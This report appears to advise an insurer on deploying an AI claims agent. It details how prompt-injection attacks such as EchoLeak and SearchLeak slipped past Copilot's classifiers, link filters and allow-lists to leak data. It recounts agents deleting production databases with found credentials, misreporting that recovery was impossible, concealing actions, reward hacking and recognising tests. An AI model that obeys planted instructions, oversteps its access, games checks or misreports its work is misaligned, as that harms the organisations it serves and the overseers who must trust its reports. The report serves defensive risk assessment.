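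That person may see nothing wrong. Attackers can also plant instructions not to mention the manipulation, and the model may then give a plausible reason for what it did. If the insurer's claims handler sees only the agent's summary and proposed payment, they are relying on the model that the letter has steered. Showing the handler the original letter helps, although a busy person can still miss tiny or hidden print.

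### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on it, called EchoLeak, that began with a single email from outside the organization. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. It then followed the instructions planted in the email and put some of that material into a web address in its answer.

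*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the protections that should have prevented this. The first was a classifier, a program that checked incoming text for injection attempts. The researchers worded their email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.

The next protection removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It caught links written in the usual way but missed those in an alternative notation that puts the address elsewhere in the text. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made Copilot present the address as an image, which browsers load automatically.

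The last barrier was a list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received was. The browser sent that service an address on the attacker's server that contained the confidential text, and the service fetched it, which delivered the text to the attacker. The employee saw at most a broken image, and the planted text included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email.

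The protections checked for suspicious wording, the format of a link, or the name of a site, all of which are easier to recognise than the theft itself. Any one could have stopped a cruder attack, but none changed the fact that a stranger's email and the company's secrets were in the same prompt and the answer could trigger a request to the outside world.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the attack in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the alternative link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from drawing on outside messages in some situations. Excluding these messages gives stronger protection because planted text cannot steer a model that never receives it, but Copilot may then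 miss a customer's email that the employee needed.

Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and ran no experiments, so their ratings of possible defences are informed guesses. They also contradict themselves. They write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but their comparison of defences marks a default of using only internal sources as failing to prevent the automatic leak. The first claim is more convincing. The contradiction may come from treating a default that users can override as if it were a strict rule.

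### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to attack the same product. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link carried text for Copilot's enterprise search box, and Copilot treated that text as instructions. It searched the employee's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. Email titles can be valuable to a thief because some contain one-time login codes.

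Copilot had a safeguard that turned risky page code in its answers into harmless plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Browsers display an answer as it arrives, so the employee's browser had already requested the image by then. The list of permitted sites failed much as it had in EchoLeak, this time because it included Bing, whose image search would fetch an address supplied by the attacker and so send the data out.

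Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Varonis sells data security products and has a reason to make such findings sound alarming, but Microsoft's rating supports its account. The most revealing detail is that the permitted-sites list failed repeatedly. Microsoft had closed one relay in 2025, but in 2026 another of its own services could serve the same purpose. SearchLeak also avoided the checks on incoming email because the planted text arrived through a search link.

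OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes another vulnerability that Varonis later found in the personal and business versions of Copilot. Microsoft patched it in August. The attack again used a specially built link. Also in August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

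Copilot's supplier could fix the product for all its customers at once. The insurer assembled its own agent, so its staff would have to find and close such routes themselves. They could start by listing every address that the agent, its tools and the claims handlers' browsers can contact, then checking which of those services will forward a request elsewhere.

### The confused deputy

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used an employee's permission to read files. The procurement agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario has much broader permissions, including the power to approve payments. An attacker's request sent through the agent passes the finance system's check because the agent is allowed to approve payments, and nothing checks whether the person behind the request has that authority. The damage can then spread because other agents in the scenario have come to trust the procurement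 agent's output.

The attacker can also be an insider. In another example from Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad rights so it can install updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and, in the same message, to tidy up the firewall's logs. The agent does both, deleting evidence that an investigator might need.

With ordinary software, developers can fix a confused deputy by making it pass on the identity of whoever made the request, so that the next system can check that person's rights. This only partly solves the problem for an AI agent. When a claims handler asks the agent to process a letter, the request comes from the handler, so any instructions planted in the letter take effect under the handler's name. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit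 what a confused model can do.

The insurer's shared service account makes that difficult. A single letter could in principle affect customers unrelated to it through this account. The agent and the website use the same login, so the mainframe cannot block the agent from doing anything it allows the website to do. If staff suspect that a letter has steered the agent, they cannot suspend the account without also taking down the website and the reporting tools.

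The investigation is then harder because the mainframe's log identifies neither the agent nor the letter that steered it. Monitoring software trained on normal activity may not raise an alarm either. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's tool calls and everything it reads and writes. Failed calls deserve particular attention because attackers often need several tries to get an attack working.

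More logging has drawbacks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs can be huge and repetitive, and that a decision spread over several agents may leave only fragments in each log. The insurer's logs would also contain copies of medical letters, which need protection. A modest first step would be to give each letter a reference number and record that number with every tool call and proposed payment. Staff could then trace a bad payment back to the letter, even if the mainframe's own log is never improved.

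### What filters can do

A filter examines text before the model reads it or after the model writes it. The simplest kind compares the text with a list of known attack phrases. David C is wary of this because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. A classifier trained on many examples copes better with new wording, but the EchoLeak attack got past one because it was worded like routine office correspondence. For an insurer, a stricter filter would flag more honest letters, since they are also full of requests, and claims staff would have to deal with every false alarm.

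Good results against a fixed set of attacks can also mislead. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, easily beat defences whose reported attack success rate had been zero. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor whether anyone has studied the defence and then tried to get round it. David C advises caution about products that claim to stop prompt injection.

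Filters are still worth having because they catch careless and copied attacks, and a blocked letter can alert staff to an attempted attack. Marking outside text as data also makes injection harder, according to Microsoft research that David C cites, and it adds little overhead. Neither measure stops every attack, so the insurer needs other protections as well.

### What training has achieved

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built because human testers could not find weaknesses fast enough. OpenAI rewards this attacker for finding injections that work, then trains its models to resist them.

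In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted indirect prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August that 3.77% of attacks succeeded against Sol. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 0.21% for Astra. In another test, OpenAI filled a simulated message board with improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

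But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it against injection, so part of the improvement may be skill at resisting one particular attacker. Testing with attacks from another source helps check this. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to break AI models, supplied 1,810 attacks from its contests earlier in the year. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is still a clear improvement, though roughly threefold instead of eighteenfold. The two tests count success differently, so those ratios are only roughly comparable.

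Cheaper models from the same family may be less resistant to attack. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese-language report on OpenAI's October system card, gives scores for resistance to indirect attacks of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If the October test was the same as September's, indirect attacks succeeded against Sol about fourteen times as often as against Astra. An organisation that tests its agent with the best model and then switches to a cheaper one should test again.

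### Current success rates

The rates below mean little without the number of attempts they are based on, because an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed.

| Test in 2026 | Model | Attempts | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's attacks, reported by OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | up to 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Same test | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
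| OpenAI's own indirect test, September | GPT-6 Astra | average for one attempt | 0.21% |
| OpenAI's own indirect test, October | GPT-6 Sol | not given | 2.87% |
| Same test | GPT-6 Luna | not given | 4.20% |
| Gray Swan's public contest, November | 24 models | average for one attempt | 0.3% to 11.4% |

The November range comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The range combines injections with jailbreaks, in which users try to persuade a model to give forbidden help, so it is only a rough guide to the risk from an injection in a letter. The September figures are no longer the newest, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) was published on 17 November.

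In June Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result to date on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario.

However, a model's resistance to attack in coding tests is weak evidence of its resistance when it operates a screen, which is the only way to connect an agent to some legacy systems. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models probably resist these attacks better, but an organisation whose agent types into a mainframe terminal should look for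 test results from screen-operating agents or run its own tests.

The most detailed public evidence comes from a Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in March. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3% of attempts), including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

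Those models are now old, but two of the findings may well still hold. More capable models were only slightly harder to steer, which means an organisation cannot infer resistance from a high score on other tasks. Some attack strategies also worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so switching suppliers may offer less protection than it seems to.

Contest participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a claimant attacking the insurer would have to guess how the agent works. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A real attacker may get further by sending a second letter after seeing the reply to the first, and a former employee may already know the agent's tools.

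Short test scenarios may also miss weaknesses that appear in longer work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark had broken. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from such results, but they are a good reason not to assume a model is immune because no attacks succeeded on one benchmark.

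The probability that the insurer will lose money depends not only on these percentages but also on how many people try, how often they can try again, and what the agent can do when an attack succeeds. The insurer cannot control how many people try and can only partly influence how often they retry, but it decides what the agent can do. David C suggests assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and not using a language model at all if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. With the shared service account, such an attacker could make any payment on the mainframe. If the agent that reads letters had its own account and could only propose a payment on the claim it was handling, the attacker could at worst make a bad proposal, which a claims handler would still have to approve.

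## How a deployed agent can do damage without an attacker

The insurer's claims agent could damage the claims system even if every letter the insurer received were honest. It might misread an instruction, act on a wrong assumption about which system is live, take a shortcut that meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose, or carry on after something has blocked the task. These four causes often occur together, but each needs a different fix.

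### Four causes

Offices with old systems tend to have their own vocabulary. Suppose the insurer's claims handlers say "clear" when they mean releasing a held payment to the bank. A handler asks the agent to clear forty held payments, and the agent deletes them. A new employee could make the same mistake, but would probably ask a colleague first or notice after the first deletion. Some misreadings stray much further from the request. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, johanstivenrengifo described asking the built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database, set up a new one, and replaced the disk, which held about 400 MB of production backups, with an empty one. A read-only login would have limited the agent to the analysis the customer wanted.

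An agent working on a mainframe can easily mistake the live system for the test system. The test and live regions may have identical screens except for one letter in a corner, which staff check out of habit. Or the agent may log in to the right region and run a test job that still points to the live claims file, because someone set it up that way decades ago. Instructing the agent never to touch production doesn't help, because it already believes it is working on the test system. The fix is to give the agent a login that doesn't work on the live system. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported such a mix-up in July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

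AI researchers call the shortcut specification gaming, or reward hacking when an agent cheats an automatic check or score. For example, the insurer might judge its agent by the number of claims open for more than thirty days. The agent could close each old claim and reopen it under a new number with today's date. The count would fall to zero, but no claimant would get paid any sooner. Here the insurer has to fix the measure, perhaps by counting days from the postmark on the original letter, which the agent cannot edit.

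An agent keeps trying partly because its loop prompts the model for another step after a failed tool call, whereas a clerk who finds a file locked usually calls someone or goes home. Suppose the agent has to post a correction while the nightly batch run has the claims file locked. It finds the shared service account's password in an old script and uses it to stop the program holding the lock. The agent can then post the correction, but stopping the program also prevents that night's payments from going out. Removing stray passwords would help, and so would telling the agent that stopping and handing the task to a person is an acceptable result.

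### Replit, July 2025

SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent, which writes and runs software for users, when it deleted the production database. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone. The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. Operators should not rely on the agent that caused the damage to determine whether the data can be recovered.

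The agent was doing development work, but it could write to the live database because Replit did not automatically separate development and production databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. Fortune (2025) reported that the company then made that separation automatic, improved its rollback system, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

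### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon, by contrast, blamed user error rather than its AI for a December interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, that reportedly lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times made the incident public in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which The Decoder summarises in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, and it deleted the system to rebuild it. Employees cited by the Financial Times said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

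Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It said storage and databases were unaffected and no customers had enquired about the event. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It also called the Financial Times's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper only that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

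An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion no matter who approved it, and a request for authorisation should have shown the deletion to a person first. Amazon's statement addresses the role but doesn't explain why the request was missing or ineffective. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

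### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. The agent looked for a key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to tell Railway to delete a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

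The agent seems to have persisted and then acted on a wrong belief. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such an explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what led to the deletion, so the unrelated file and the command are better evidence.

Cursor had written rules meant to prevent this, and Crane's team had added more for the project. But the rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of source code. Read literally, it doesn't cover deleting a disk through a hosting company's interface, although any engineer would see that the same caution applied.

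The key could also do far more than PocketOS realised. Crane's team had created it to manage web domains and says that Railway gave no warning that it could delete production data. Crane also claims that Railway offers no way to limit what a key can do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that narrower keys existed but this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious.

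The lack of an undo in Railway's API matters more for owners of legacy systems. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, but the agent used an API, which Abdelwahab calls a "legacy endpoint", that deleted the volume immediately. A Railway employee's reply in *Postgress volume lost* shows that the same gap had already affected another customer in mid-April. Old systems that check for a second signature only in the application have the same weakness, because an agent that bypasses the application also bypasses the check.

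Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours too. It also keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. An insurer that runs its own mainframe has no hosting company to recover its data, so it needs a backup that the agent can't access with any of its credentials.

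These accidents have continued as models have improved. In October, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of a TV show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. None of these cases involved a mainframe, but a mainframe's coarser permissions would probably have made such mistakes harder to contain.

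### Access error or model error

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. The role explains why the deletion was possible and how far it could reach, but not why the agent deleted a system it was supposed to fix. Critics blame the model's judgement, which can explain that choice. The extent of the damage still depended on the agent's permissions, since the same bad decision under a narrow login would have produced only an error message.

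The PocketOS database would probably have survived if the agent had shown better judgment or if its key had been more limited. A careful engineer with the same key would not have deleted a volume to fix a credential mismatch, and a key limited to web domains would have prevented the agent from doing so. Since both were causes, much of the argument is about who should pay or change their product, and the parties have interests in the answer. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service that Kiro disrupted. Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab, whose employer wants agents to use its platform, accepts part of both explanations and writes that agents often misunderstand what separates production from staging.

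Other evidence also suggests that the risk depends on more than an agent's access. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 18 of them from METR's own tests. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. To catch such behavior, the insurer would have to monitor the harness's logs.

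Stricter instructions are a weak substitute for either remedy. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. An organisation should still write the instruction, but assume that the agent will sometimes ignore it.

The access explanation is more useful to the insurer at first, because its staff can restrict a login while only the developer can retrain the model. But some jobs require dangerous permissions. An agent that maintains the batch run must be able to stop programs, and no access rule can fully distinguish a sensible stop from a foolish one. Recording an incident simply as "user error" can also end the investigation too early. If staff correct the role without asking why the agent chose to delete and rebuild, they may deliberately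 give the next agent the same permission and lose the system again.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public incident reports, of which it classes 622 as destructive actions and 121 as severe. Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases with no attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. These counts cannot show how often agents go wrong, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period. The reports in the larger collection are also unverified.

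Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes reward-hacking rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

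In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. On a mainframe, a file with a cryptic name may look just as disposable even though the year-end run depends on it.

Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so the tracker is useful for deciding which models to exclude. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

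The average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios is much less useful for predicting how often the insurer's agent will cheat. The model could have cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. An organisation whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests, and everyone else might see none. Most claim letters probably offer less opportunity to cheat than a scenario written to detect cheating.

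Other tests give quite different rates for the same models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two are tied on Gray Swan's tracker. Adding a line that described one environment as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate there from 34% to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1's. peralice calls these quick experiments very tentative, but they suggest that a low cheating rate may partly reflect the model recognising a test.

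Seeing other agents cheat can also make an agent more likely to cheat. In experiments on about 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33% cheated in the first round, when they could see no earlier work by teammates, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. If the insurer's agents can read one another's closed cases, one bad shortcut could become the usual method.

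Studies of real use avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2%. These rates may not apply to claims handling, because the study covered only coding and its agents were older than the best models on the tracker.

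### What a small rate means over 10,000 tasks

The true rate in ordinary work is unknown, so the table shows the expected number of tasks with cheating if the insurer's rate is the same as the tracker's, a tenth of it, or a hundredth of it.

| Model | Tracker rate | Same rate, 10,000 tasks | A tenth of the rate | A hundredth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
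| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 410 | 41 | about 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,280 | 628 | about 63 |

Even the lowest rate in the table leaves a substantial risk over many tasks. If each task has an independent probability *p* of cheating, the chance of at least one case in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.008%, a hundredth of Astra's tracker rate, the chance is about 55% over 10,000 tasks.

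Most of these cases would not cost the insurer money. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 letters a month and cheats on 80. If one in ten of those leads to a wrong payment proposal, and claims handlers catch three-quarters of the wrong proposals, two wrong payments a month would reach the bank. The clerks who used to do the work may well have made more mistakes than that, so this figure alone is no reason to reject the agent.

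But copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas clerks' mistakes vary from day to day. After a storm, the insurer might receive 500 similar claims for roof damage, and a shortcut that works on one would work on all of them before that night's batch run. The average also leaves out misread instructions and mix-ups between test and live systems, which involve no cheating. A single mix-up that deleted the claims file could cost more than many years of two bad payments a month.

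## What model evaluations establish and what they miss

Before the insurer connects a model to its mainframe, its staff can read hundreds of pages of the developer's test results. They need to know whether this agent, with its tools and service account, will damage the claims system, but hardly any published test measures that directly. It is also easy to mistake a good result on one kind of test for a good result on another.

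### Four kinds of test

A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do. For example, the insurer might test whether the model can work out from an old COBOL program how to stop the nightly batch run. Testers usually remove obstacles that could hold the model back. For its ExploitGym hacking tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products and allowed some models far more reasoning time than customers can get. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a better prompt or tool might have led to success.

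A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. A model that can stop the batch run may never do so, or may do so whenever a locked file holds it up. The cheating rates on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measure propensity in invented scenarios, but developers can also look at real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases within the company where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single reply from the model, so an agent that needs twenty replies per letter produces 200,000 completions over 10,000 letters. At a rate of 0.01%, 20 of those would be such cases.

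A safeguard test measures what a product blocks, regardless of how the underlying model tends to behave. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A capability score for the model therefore applies to both products, while a safeguard score is valid only for the one tested. Safeguards should also be tested for whether they block harmless requests. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some, and these may well include an insurer's request for help attacking its own firewall rule to check that it works.

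A test of the whole deployed system covers the model, the harness, the tools, the credentials, the old software and the people who approve the work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that subtle incompatibilities are more likely to cause failures when components are tightly coupled. COBOL programs, for instance, often store money without a decimal point and treat the last two digits as pence. If the model proposes a payment of "1250", meaning £1,250, and the interface passes those digits on unchanged, the mainframe pays £12.50. The model, the interface and the mainframe could each pass their own tests, and the payment would still be wrong.

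### What a system card covers

Developers publish evaluation results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers capability, propensity and safeguards in detail. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November card, lists similar topics, including outside testing by METR and the AI Security Institute.

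A reader has to check whether each result describes the model alone or the model with its production safeguards. Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 respond to malicious requests as coding agents without the additional safeguards used in production. The model refused 90.3% of those requests, and those safeguards would presumably have stopped some of the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise describes agent tests without them. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often, so a buyer who looked only at helpfulness would have picked it without seeing that weakness.

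System cards include some tests of complete products, but these are the developer's own products. Anthropic ran part of its safety tests on its chat service, claude.ai, and found that the safety instructions there improved the model's handling of harmful requests. It could not have run the same tests on the insurer's claims system because it doesn't have the COBOL programs, the shared service account or a list of what depends on the batch run. The insurer may not have that list either. Legacy systems also differ from customer to customer, so a result from one mainframe would be weak evidence about another. A system card can help the insurer reject a model, but the insurer still has to test its own deployment.

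### A different harness and different tools

After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency was lower by a factor of more than 100 with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a harness gives a model before any task) than with the lighter, generic system prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

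This figure may describe the best case, since OpenAI writes only that the rate "can drop" that far. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI's report also attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a problem. If the original rate were 20%, the new one would be 0.2%, or 20 cases in 10,000 tasks. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its customers faced less risk than its tests had found.

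Even so, a much smaller effect would make scores from one harness a poor guide to results in another. The insurer wrote its own harness, so its agent may behave more like OpenAI's research models than like Codex, even though the insurer pays for the same model as everyone else. Adding strict warnings to the prompt may not remove the difference, since the strictest warning in Kouremetis's experiment reduced cheating only about fourfold.

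The success rate of attacks also depends on the tools a model uses, and the gap between coding and operating a screen persists in newer models. Anthropic reports that when attackers had up to 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, planted instructions succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a graphical screen, 0.3% in coding, and 0.0% when it called tools through a programming interface. The average was 1.0%. If the insurer's agent worked by clicking through screens, the average would understate its risk about fourfold. A mainframe terminal may also differ from the screens in the test.

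### Fixed attack lists

These injection rates come from 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from its public contests because they worked against several models. Contestants had tailored many of the attacks to the models they were targeting, so those models usually do worse on this test. Anthropic therefore reports scores only for models that the contestants did not target. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate doesn't cover attacks designed for it, which a criminal who wants the insurer's money will use against the insurer's agent.

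A defence that performs well in its original evaluation can fail against attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. The AI Security Institute's hacking tasks were saturated, and so was Anthropic's test of whether a model could run a covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in that test's two scenarios, and Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. A benchmark's highest achievable score can also be below 100%. OpenAI found that no model had ever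 solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and a model that solved all the others would score 78%.

METR rates tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it is expected to complete half the time. Long tasks are scarce, which makes long time horizons hard to measure. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks, of which there were only about 230, probably causes more uncertainty than the choice of statistical method.

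In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on some tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and found rapid improvement. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One likely reason is the expert time required. If two experts attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, they need 3,200 hours in total before any model is tested. Another difficulty is that some important work has no answer a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

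Even with a precise time horizon, the insurer could not predict much about how a model would perform on its mainframe. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear instructions, and METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than with an automatic check. The insurer's work depends on rules that only long-serving staff know, so a model with a horizon of many hours may fail at a ten-minute correction. The insurer also needs an agent that is right far more than half the time, but METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

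### Models that recognise a test

The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 with tools that read signs of the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these signs linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behaviour audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct the model's other scores.

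In peralice's experiment in one environment, a line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate by about four-fifths but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If this small experiment is right, a method that gave fairly accurate results for Fable 5.1 may no longer work for Fable 5.2. peralice also nearly misread another set of results. Some runs that the grader had marked as cheating looked like grading errors because Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as legitimate, but the numbers in its descriptions did not match those in its code.

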